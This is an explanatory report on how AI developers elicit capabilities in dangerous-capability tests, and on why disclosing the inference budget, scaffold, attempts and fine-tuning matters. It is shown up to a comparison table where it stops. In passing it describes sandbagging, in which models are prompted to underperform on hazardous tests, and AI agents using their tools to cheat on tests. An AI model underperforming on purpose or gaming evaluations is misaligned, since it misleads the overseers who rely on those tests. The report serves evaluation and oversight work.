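# Mandatory disclosure of how AI developers elicit capabilities in safety tests

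## What is capability elicitation, and why would an outsider need to know how it was done?

Capability elicitation means getting an artificial intelligence (AI) model, after its main training is over, to show the most it can do on a test. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques. Testers can prompt the model to plan, give it a command line or internet access, pick the best of several answers, or run it inside software that takes it through a long task step by step.

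These techniques matter most in tests for dangerous capabilities. Before a company releases a powerful model, it checks whether the model could help someone do things like make a biological weapon or break into a protected computer network. If the model does badly, the company can cite the result as a reason to release it with ordinary safeguards. But the model may have done badly either because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring it out, which is called under-elicitation. Nobody can tell which from the score alone, so people debate whether the law should make developers report how they tested as well as what they found. California, New York and the European Union already require the largest developers to report on their safety work in some form.

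### How safety decisions come to rest on a test

A dangerous capability test uses a substitute task because nobody wants to try the real harm. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, divides such a test into four steps. The developer decides what harm to measure, builds a proxy task that resembles it, elicits the model's best performance on the proxy, and then extrapolates from the proxy to the harm. For hacking, the proxy might be a set of practice computers with planted weaknesses. If the testers elicit the model's performance poorly, they extrapolate from a number that is too low.

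Developers publish the results in a model report, a document released with the model that describes its tests. Many companies call it a system card or model card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that companies cite these results to support important claims about a model's level of risk. A current example is OpenAI's (2026) system card for GPT-6 Astra, to which the company was still adding results weeks after the release.

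The claims usually compare a model's abilities with a threshold, a level of ability that the company has fixed in advance and tied to particular safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls such thresholds a core component of companies' safety frameworks and says that capability assessments inform the decisions that follow. The top threshold for hacking in OpenAI's framework is "Critical". Before Astra's release, OpenAI explained that a model can meet this threshold in two ways, both without close human guidance. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Astra met the threshold, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened its protections as a result.

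Elicitation matters more when a developer concludes that a model has not crossed a capability threshold than when it concludes that the model has. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. To check such a judgment, a reader has to know how hard the company tried to get the model to cross the threshold.

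Outsiders need to know how capabilities were elicited because a failed test proves less than a successful one. A model that breaks into a practice computer without cheating can do so, however clumsy the testers were, but a failure shows only that the model failed under those conditions. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), a technical paper on drawing out hidden abilities, says that tests that work only through the model's inputs give a lower bound on capability. AI developers accept this too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) states that "capability claims are only as strong as the elicitation behind them".

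### What a score of 5% leaves open

Suppose a developer reports that its new model solves 5% of a set of 100 hacking tasks. In each task, the model must break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden string of characters, so success is easy to check. The developer concludes that the model poses little threat to real networks. An outsider would need to know how the test was run before accepting that conclusion.

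The 95 failures could have different causes. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, separates "real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, from "spurious" ones that have little to do with underlying ability and that a small fix would remove. Many spurious failures come from prompting, meaning the written instructions the model receives and how it responds to them. A bug may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit its answer unchecked with most of its allowance unused. If the model refused 60 of the 100 tasks and solved five of the other 40, its success rate on the tasks it tried was 12.5%, and nobody knows how it would have done on the rest. METR advises fixing spurious failures and rerunning the task, or else counting the run as a success. It offered this scheme as an informed guess that it had not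 yet tested in full, but even a rough sorting of the 95 failures would be more useful to an outsider than the total alone.

A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed the next time. When sampling outputs, testers choose how much randomness to allow, how many attempts to give the model, and how to combine them into a single score. If the 5% is an average over single attempts, two very different models could have produced it. One solves the same five tasks every time and never solves the others, so ten attempts at each task would leave it at 5%. The other has a 5% chance at every task on every attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of solving a given task at least once is about 40% in ten tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and above 99% in a hundred.

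A "pass@k" score counts a task as solved when any of k attempts succeeds. An attacker who can see at once whether a break-in has worked will care more about that score than about the average. OpenAI's playbook suggests that reports also consider the expected cost of each success. The second model's headline figure is 5%, which means it needs 20 attempts on average, but at $10 an attempt a successful break-in costs only about $200.

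A model's score can also depend on its tools and scaffold. Tools are outside functions the model can call, such as a command line, a web browser or a network scanner. A scaffold is the software around the model that lets it act in steps, use those tools, keep notes and retry. Without a command line, the model can describe a break-in but cannot carry one out. With a poor scaffold, it may lose a password it found an hour earlier because the software discarded the early part of a long session. OpenAI, which uses the word "harness" for the scaffold together with the prompts and tools, says a model may finish a long task in a harness that saves its progress and retries failed actions, yet never finish it in a simpler one. The company now asks outside testers to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, because users are likely to rely on that kind of interface. An outsider would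 want to know whether the 5% came from a comparable setup or a minimal one.

The inference budget is the most time, money or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) that the model may spend on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so a failure may mean only that the run needed more budget. If the score was still rising when the testers stopped, the 5% is a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers have to measure how much a larger budget changes such scores, and the effect can be large. In the example, the outsider needs to know how many of the 95 failed runs ended with a wrong answer or a dead end, and how many hit the limit.

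Evaluation fine-tuning is extra training that testers give a model so that a test reveals more of its capabilities. It may train the model not to refuse requests, or give it practice with the tools. Whether a fair test should include it depends on who the testers are imitating. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or if thieves steal them, attackers can retrain the model as they like. METR adds that even when users can't retrain a widely available model, they will try many prompts and tools. How much effort the testers should put in also depends on who they are imitating. Two engineers working for a week may be a reasonable substitute for a lone amateur, but not for a state's hacking unit.

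Fine-tuning can also lower a model's score. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI model report in which the version with safeguards outscored the version without them on two chemical and biological tests, which suggests that the training to remove refusals may have damaged the model's performance. So if a developer reports only that it "fine-tuned the model for testing," readers can't tell whether the fine-tuning raised or lowered the 5%.

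A margin of error doesn't account for differences in how capabilities were elicited. If a model succeeds at five of 100 tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), describes such an interval as covering the scores to expect on a different set of similar questions. The interval applies only to the same model in the same setup, so a better scaffold could raise the score well past 11% without contradicting it.

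### Why a developer might test too little

Good elicitation takes skilled staff and a lot of computing time, and more elicitation tends to raise scores. Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks because they make the model look strong. McCaslin and colleagues cite research which found that companies tested several variants of a model and overfitted to particular benchmarks. On a test for dangerous capabilities, the incentive reverses, because a high score can lead to expensive safeguards or delay the release. *AI Sandbagging*, by van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, lists developers among those who may have an incentive for a test to understate what an AI system can do.

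OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests how strong test results can slow a developer's work. While still preparing the model, OpenAI announced that preliminary test results were too strong to rule out the Critical level. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company slowed development for a time while it strengthened protections. In August it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, for two weeks on its latest models bound for release. The pause was partly due to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the test results do not account for the whole delay.

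The episode also counts against the most cynical view of developers, because OpenAI published an inconvenient result and accepted the delay. An incentive to under-test does not prove that any company has acted on it. But it does make a company's assurance that it tried hard weak evidence by itself, like a car maker's word on its own emissions.

Under-testing doesn't require bad faith either. McCaslin and colleagues describe companies producing model reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with many teams under intense time pressure. A team with ten days left before a launch will stop eliciting after ten days, whether or not the score has levelled off. METR also mentions the worry that a developer might deliberately adjust a model to fail the specific tasks in a test while keeping most of its underlying ability. Active elicitation makes this harder. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't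 support their claims*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of under-eliciting their models and of sharing too little for outsiders to tell how serious the problem is.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Van der Weij and colleagues prompted two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their scores on harmless ones.

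### Who would read a disclosure

Different readers can use an account of the testing in different ways. Academics, journalists, rival developers and other members of the public have only the published text to work from. From it, they can see that the model in the example had one attempt per task and a basic scaffold, and discount the 5% for that reason. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that outside readers can suggest improvements and that other developers can adopt the methods.

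An independent evaluator with access to the model can also rerun the 100 tasks with a better scaffold or a larger budget. If the score climbs to 30%, the developer's conclusion becomes doubtful. METR recommends this kind of check, in which a second team tries to improve substantially on the first team's result. With an account of the original method, the second team can start where the first one stopped.

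A regulator may not have the staff to rerun the tests, but the law can give it the power to demand missing details, compare the effort behind one company's 5% with that behind another's, and penalise false statements. It can also receive material that would be unsafe to publish, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. ISED therefore suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer itself, though it recommends that evaluators start from as much openness as possible.

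For all of these readers, the quality of the disclosure is separate from the quality of the testing. McCaslin and colleagues built their standard to grade only the disclosure, so a company can satisfy it in full with a badly flawed test. If a developer writes "one attempt per task, bare-bones scaffold, two-minute limit" beside the 5%, the test was poor, but the disclosure lets readers see how little they can rely on the figure.

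## How much can the testing method change the measured capability?

Changing the testing method can leave a score almost unchanged or roughly double it. In experiments from 2025 and 2026 that kept the model fixed and changed only the test conditions, results moved by between a fraction of a percentage point and more than 35 points. The size of the shift depends on the kind of task and the quality of the original setup, so nobody can apply a standard correction to a score whose test conditions are unknown.

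### Early estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques applied to a model after its main training, such as tools, better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Other researchers had tested these techniques on many different benchmarks, so Davidson and colleagues converted the results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is their estimate of how many times as much computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the technique. A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much as training with five times the computing power.

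In one case from the survey, a small version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model submitted the one it rated highest. Together they outperformed a version of GPT-3 that had taken about 26 times more compute to train. Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

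Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also warned that the choice of benchmarks may have exaggerated the gains. The models in the survey were far weaker than today's. Developers already train current models to reason step by step and use tools, so testers have less to gain by adding those things. The survey is good evidence that elicitation is cheap compared with training, but a poor guide to how much elicitation might change a 2026 score.

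### The inference budget

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI let models spend up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at a hacking task. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so a lone criminal could afford many of them. As an illustration, AISI says a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million.

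AISI later expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, AISI estimates that the horizon of the strongest models on its hacking tasks rises from about 2 hours to about 14 when the token limit is raised from 2.5 million to 50 million. The 14-hour figure must be partly extrapolated, since AISI estimates that the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. "The Last Ones" is a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who set a lower limit would have reported that no model could do it.

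In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks that covered more than hacking. They used one simple scaffold and ran each task ten times. The token limit was between 5 and 30 million, depending on the benchmark, and the models could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, while in the other half they received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

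| Benchmark | Tokens: usual limit → new limit | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
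| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains come from the same runs and overlap, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath gain, 11.7 plus or minus 11, is also rough because it comes from only 12 problems.

Scores on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro barely changed because testers already run these benchmarks with large token budgets. Where the usual limits cover a range, the table shows the change from the top of that range. When AISI instead measured the change from 1 million to 10 million tokens, it found a rise of about 25% on the same two benchmarks. If a developer wrote only that it had used "a large budget", readers couldn't tell which of these situations applied.

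Newer models generally gained more from a large token budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. On AISI's 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens, although they set a low bar for improvement of one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. A developer that keeps last year's token limit may therefore underestimate its new model more than it did the old one. No model in the study is newer than April 2026, and the gap may have widened since.

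A larger token budget doesn't always raise the score. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), raising Claude Opus 4.5's limit from 8 million tokens to 32 million barely changed its time horizon. These results are a reason to report how the score changed with the budget, since a developer whose scores have levelled off can show that it stopped at a sensible point.

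Part of the gain from resubmitting comes from the scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, even if the model could not identify which one. When they graded only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points if the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points if it was not. The lower figure is more realistic for a test of dangerous knowledge, because someone asking a model for help with a weapon has no answer key. Feedback is realistic in a hacking test, because a hacker can see whether each attempt worked.

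### When the scaffold matters

The largest jump came from a change of scaffold. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The team behind its leaderboard first ran Claude Opus 4.5 in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and reported 42%. The leaderboard's page for the model, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, lists 33% for a general-purpose scaffold. Then an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team confirmed in a December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, that the model scored 78% there. After the team corrected grading errors and dropped one impossible task, the score was 95%.

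Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62%, but lowered the older Claude Opus 4.1's score by almost 10 points. The team was unsure why, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and got in the way of stronger ones.

METR tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plainer scaffold in which the model repeatedly acts and sees the result, and found no statistically significant difference. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5% of the samples, which is also not a statistically significant difference. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tests run without a human. In Codex,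 GPT-5 sometimes offered further help even though no user was present.

The two findings for Opus 4.5 are consistent if CORE-Agent held the model back and ReAct did not, which seems the most likely explanation. If so, a simple scaffold doesn't indicate a poor test, but a badly matched one can hide half of what a model can do. Readers can't judge the match from the scaffold's name, so they need to see the model's score in at least one other scaffold.

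Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared five models across three scaffolds, following a plan registered in advance. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder of the two levels tested, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 6 for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this.

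The 28-point gap is probably near the upper limit of the scaffolds' own effect. It excludes runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools from the other two. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have increased the benefit of a planning scaffold.

Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences in success. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rate differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and nearly all the differences were small enough to be chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token limit, a model would score lower in a scaffold that uses more tokens because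 it would run out sooner. A developer that discloses its scaffold but not its token limit therefore leaves out information readers need to interpret the score.

### Answer formats

Testers can also change the form of the question. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examines both this and scaffolds. It measures safety behaviour, meaning whether a model gives biased or untruthful answers, flatters the user, or refuses the wrong requests. Its figures therefore do not estimate how much capability a test might miss, but its design separates influences that other studies mix together.

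Gringras asked six models questions, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. The models were Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The ReAct scaffold lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, as did one in which a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer. Both effects fell within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating conditions as equivalent. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question into parts and hands them to separate copies of the model, lowered the score by 7.3 points.

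Much of that drop probably had little to do with safety. When the map-reduce scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies were answering a different question. When Gringras put the options back in a sample of 200 questions, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The averages also hid opposite effects on different models. On the questions about flattery, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

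In a separate experiment, Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 matched questions. Changing the format moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. One of these benchmarks, the general knowledge test MMLU, measures capability, and the models got 85% of its questions right with options to choose from and 76% without. Some of the difference may come from the marking, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones.

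The small effects of ReAct and the critic are not good evidence that scaffolds matter little in hacking tests. Most of the questions could be answered in one go, and only about a quarter of the ReAct runs used a tool at all. A scaffold can help much more when the model has to work through a network for hours.

The answer format has also hidden a difference between two models on a biology test. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests whether models can find what went wrong in laboratory procedures. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single answer from a list. o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the results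 from the two formats. In the harder one, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

SecureBio's result reflects a change to the test, not better elicitation of o3, and both models scored lower than before. But a reader would conclude from the first result that OpenAI's models had made no progress in practical virology, and would see a clear improvement in the second. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling, leaving the better model no room to score higher. That is a conjecture, since 59% is far from full marks. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, which may account for some of the change.

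OpenAI stated the format in its report, which came out before SecureBio published its recommendation. If OpenAI had left the format out, readers would have seen two identical scores and had no reason to suspect that another version of the test might show a difference between the models. They would also have had trouble comparing o3 with human virologists, because the experts' scores come from the harder format.

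### What most needs reporting

For hacking and other long tasks, developers should first disclose the inference budget and the number of attempts. A tight limit can make a capable model fail repeatedly, the problem seems to grow with newer models, and a developer can state the limits in a sentence. The number of attempts means little unless the developer also says whether the model got feedback and how the score was calculated from the attempts. The scaffold should come next. It can affect results more than the budget does, but less predictably, so a comparison with a second scaffold is more useful than a long description of the one the developer chose.

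For question-and-answer tests, which are common in biology and chemistry, the answer format and scoring rule affect measured capability more than the scaffold does. They are also the easiest details to report.

Every test result should identify the exact version of the model. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the later one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A score labelled only "Claude Mythos Preview" could belong to either version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says in its *Best Practice* that the same model's capabilities may differ materially between hosting companies, and advises testers to record which company they used.

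None of these 2025 and 2026 experiments fine-tuned a model to see how far its score would rise, so they can't show whether fine-tuning matters more or less than the budget or the scaffold. The case for reporting fine-tuning depends on the older gains that Davidson and colleagues collected, and on the fact that anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it.

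## What would a full disclosure contain?

A full disclosure would cover ten items. Six describe the test that produced the published score: the model version and its safeguards, the prompts, the sampling settings and number of attempts, the scaffold and tools, the inference budget, and any evaluation fine-tuning. Four describe the work that led up to it: staff time, checks on failed runs, the approaches the testers tried and dropped, and their rule for stopping. Several organisations have published reporting standards since 2025, and these cover the test settings much better than the earlier work.

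Most of the items take little work to report because the testers already have the information. Items that require extra runs or many hours of reading take more work.

### The test behind the score

Developers often test early versions of a model, which may be weaker than the one they release, so a report should name the version tested. It should also state which safeguards were active, since a filter that blocks an answer can make a model look incapable. One such safeguard is "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to recover what the model seems to have lost. All this takes a few sentences to report, unless the developer never tested the released version. In that case, the developer also has to estimate how the two versions differ.

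A prompt that worked well on last year's model may work poorly on a new one. Readers can judge this risk if they know how many versions of the prompt the testers tried, and on which tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to develop their prompts on one set of tasks and calculate the final score on another, typically 20–30% of the total. If testers use the same tasks for both, the prompts may fit those tasks too closely and inflate the score. In a dangerous capability test, an inflated score at least errs on the side of caution, whereas too little work on the prompts makes the model look safer than it is. Copying a prompt into a report takes minutes, although the developer may have to cut passages that show how to get past a safeguard.

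One attempt per task can understate what a model can do, so a report should give the number of attempts, how the testers combined them into a score, and the settings for each attempt. These settings include temperature, which controls how random the output is, and reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. One attempt isn't enough even at a temperature of zero. The international network points out that outputs still vary, for instance because of how a hosting company groups requests together. The settings are in the test's configuration files and are easy to report. More attempts would cost money, but a developer can disclose how many it made without making more.

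A description of the scaffold, tools and environment can show that the model lacked something an attacker would have, or that the test was too easy. Models sometimes score well by looking up answers online or finding solution files left in the test environment. Testers can simply name a public scaffold, but they need a paragraph or two to describe a custom one. Comparing it with a second scaffold costs more. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, repeating 100 hacking tasks would cost about $1,000, and the engineers' time would probably cost more than the computing.

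To tell whether a low inference budget lowered the score, readers need the limit, the share of failed runs that reached it, and the change in score as the budget grew. Testers can usually calculate the last two from logs they already have. For example, the log of a run with a limit of 50 million tokens also shows whether the model had succeeded by 10 million. Estimating scores at smaller budgets this way is less reliable if the testers told the model its limit, because the model may have paced its work to fit.

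Fine-tuning a model for an evaluation can lower its score as well as raise it, so readers need to know what data the testers used, how they trained the model and how much computing power they used. Readers can then compare that computing power with what someone who stole the weights could obtain. This description takes a paragraph. The testers must also run the model on a harmless test before and after the training to show that it did no damage.

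### The work that led up to it

Staff time shows whether anyone made a serious attempt to elicit a model's capabilities. A low score after one engineer has worked for three days is weak evidence that the model is safe. The sample report that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to illustrate good practice describes six full-time researchers working on elicitation for eight weeks, plus 120 hours from outside specialists. Hours are a crude measure, since a skilled team with good software can do in a day what takes another team a week. But a rough estimate is easy to produce, and a developer would find it hard to present a very small number of hours as a thorough effort.

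Checks on failed runs expose spurious failures, such as refusals and software faults. The international network recommends reading transcripts, the full records of what the model did, and sorting the failures into categories. Successful runs need checking too, because NIST, the US standards institute, reports that AI agents can use their tools to cheat on tests. It built a program to search its old transcripts for cheating. These checks are among the more time-consuming items. At 15 minutes each, reading 95 failed runs would take about 24 hours. An AI model can scan them faster, but people still have to check a sample of its judgements.

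A full disclosure would list the approaches that the testers tried and dropped, to guard against selective reporting. A developer that wants a low score could abandon a scaffold that scored 12% and publish the result from one that scored 5%. The list also helps outside experts notice any obvious method that testers acting in good faith may have overlooked. The international network tells evaluators to record each change to the test, why they made it and how it affected the results. Testers who do this as they go can attach the log, but reconstructing it months later would take much longer and be less reliable.

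A full disclosure would include the stopping rule, meaning how the testers decided when to stop trying to raise the score. They may have stopped because several changes in a row made no difference, or because the launch date arrived. The most misleading rule would be to keep improving the test only while the score stays comfortably below the developer's threshold, which a reader couldn't detect from the final settings. If the testers write down a rule before they start, they can later report whether they followed it. Reporting this takes two sentences, though a promise to continue until the score levels off could make the testing much longer.

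### The STREAM standard

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, is a checklist for model reports. It grew out of an earlier checklist that team member Luca Righetti had written for judging reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. The three lead authors each expanded that list separately, merged their drafts, and then took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people used a near-final draft to grade two recent model reports, and the team reworded the criteria after hearing where they had trouble.

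McCaslin and colleagues wanted developers to be able to follow STREAM without much more effort than a rigorous test already takes. When they wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. They also replaced vague questions with specific ones to make empty compliance difficult. For example, a report has to give the qualifications of the experts who wrote the test, not just say that experts wrote it.

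The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- Threat relevance (3 criteria) covers which harm the test relates to, what score would count as evidence for or against the capability, and a sample question.
- Test construction, grading and scoring (9) covers the number and format of the questions, the answer key, and the people or AI models that marked the answers.
- Model elicitation (3) covers the model version, the safeguards and the techniques.
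- Model performance (3) covers the scores, their uncertainty with the number of runs, and results under other test conditions.
- Baseline performance (5) covers how people did on the same test, or another point of comparison.
- Results interpretation (5) covers the developer's conclusions, what evidence would have overturned them, and any notable disagreement about them.

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, a multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the "minimum" and a full point for meeting "full credit". The information must be in the model report, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in a separate paper about the benchmark.

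The three elicitation criteria work as follows.

| Criterion | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether each had full or reduced safeguards | If the developer did not test the released version, an estimate of how its capability differs |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active in each test, and whether the testers tried to get past them | How hard they tried, for example in hours, or why they did not try; where relevant, how far refusals affected the test |
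| Elicitation techniques | How the testers prompted the model and sampled its answers, which tools and scaffold it had, and any fine-tuning | A high degree of detail, including the fine-tuning data, how the testers designed the prompts, the sampling settings, and the limit on tokens or time |

Under STREAM, a developer can therefore earn half a point for its elicitation techniques without giving a token limit. This minimum is reasonable for the tests STREAM covers. Version 1 applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, where the answer format often matters more than the budget, and STREAM requires developers to report the format even to meet the minimum. McCaslin and colleagues say it would be relatively straightforward to extend the standard to hacking. That extension should add the token limit and the number of attempts to the minimum.

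"A high degree of detail" is vague for a standard that aims to limit subjective judgement. Two graders could disagree about whether a page on prompting is detailed enough. A list of required fields would be easier to enforce, and McCaslin and colleagues already provide one for resource limits and sampling settings.

The standard handles ablations better. To meet the minimum, a developer must report what happened when it changed an important test condition, or state that it did not try. Changing only the sampling method usually doesn't count. But the team's invented example shows why developers should change conditions one at a time. Extra scaffolding raises the score from 47.3% to 52.6%. A larger resource limit combined with picking the best of five answers then raises it to 63.7%, and the reader can't tell which of those two changes produced the last 11 points.

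STREAM does not require developers to list the approaches they dropped, state a rule for stopping or, in general, report staff time. The sample report includes staff time, so the team evidently thought it was useful. A developer can leave out sensitive details if an independent body sees them and the model report includes a statement from that body. This arrangement depends on someone outside the company being able to judge what the developer did. The same is true of assessing the quality of the testing, which STREAM does not grade. Version 1 of STREAM was still current in October 2025, when Reed and colleagues compared it with real model reports.

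### How the other standards compare

The best-practice document that the international network published in July 2026 is stronger than STREAM on the history of a test. The network advises evaluators to record the settings they tried, the ones they discarded and the reasons for their final choice. But it wrote the document for outside evaluators, and in most places it tells them to document these things without saying they should publish them. It also leaves agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to work through a long task, to other guidance, although most of the hacking tests that developers rely on are agentic.

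Canada's guidance is broader and less specific. ISED says evaluators should at least state the purpose of a test, its method, the model and settings, the limits on how to interpret the results, and any conflicts of interest. Conflicts of interest matter when a developer hires an outside company to test its model. ISED also says expectations should be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk, which would support demanding more from the largest developers than from a university laboratory.

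The US guidance is a draft called AI 800-2, which gives voluntary advice to technical staff. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced it in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The international network was still citing that first draft in July. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft suggests reporting results for each task as well as the total, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Task-by-task results from repeated attempts would show whether a model always succeeds on the same tasks. The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times in their own study, want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, while the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

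Unlike the network's document, the NIST draft covers agentic tests in some depth. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises it for including scaffolds, limits on tokens, time and cost, and conditions for ending an open-ended task. Those conditions determine when the model stops working on a task, but they don't cover when testers should stop trying to improve the test.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording the circumstances of an evaluation. As McCaslin and colleagues describe it, a card lists any independent review and any limits on resources, such as computing power and access to data. It could therefore show that an outside evaluator found no danger because it had little computing power, which a list of prompts and settings would not.

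Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, took a different approach, partly because developers have seldom filled in long forms voluntarily. Their software gathers published results from existing databases, puts them in a common format and marks what is missing. To decide what a good report should contain, the team reviewed 52 papers and sorted 730 recommendations. The software mainly checks for a few basic settings, including the temperature, token limit, prompt template and reasoning setting. Among roughly 100,000 results, the team found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one of these. A guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the project, tells developers that most such gaps are "cheap to close".

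The table compares the standards on the ten items, with a separate row for safeguards. The NIST column is based on the two comments, so a dash there means only that neither comment mentions the item. The last column shows the main details that *Evaluation Cards* collects about a test run. *Audit Cards* is not in the table because it mostly concerns the setting of an evaluation.

| Item | STREAM | International network | ISED | NIST draft | Evaluation Cards |
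|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes | Yes, with the hosting company | Yes | – | Yes |
| Active safeguards | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Prompts | Description; design process for full credit | Every change and its effect | Yes | Sensitivity to wording | Template |
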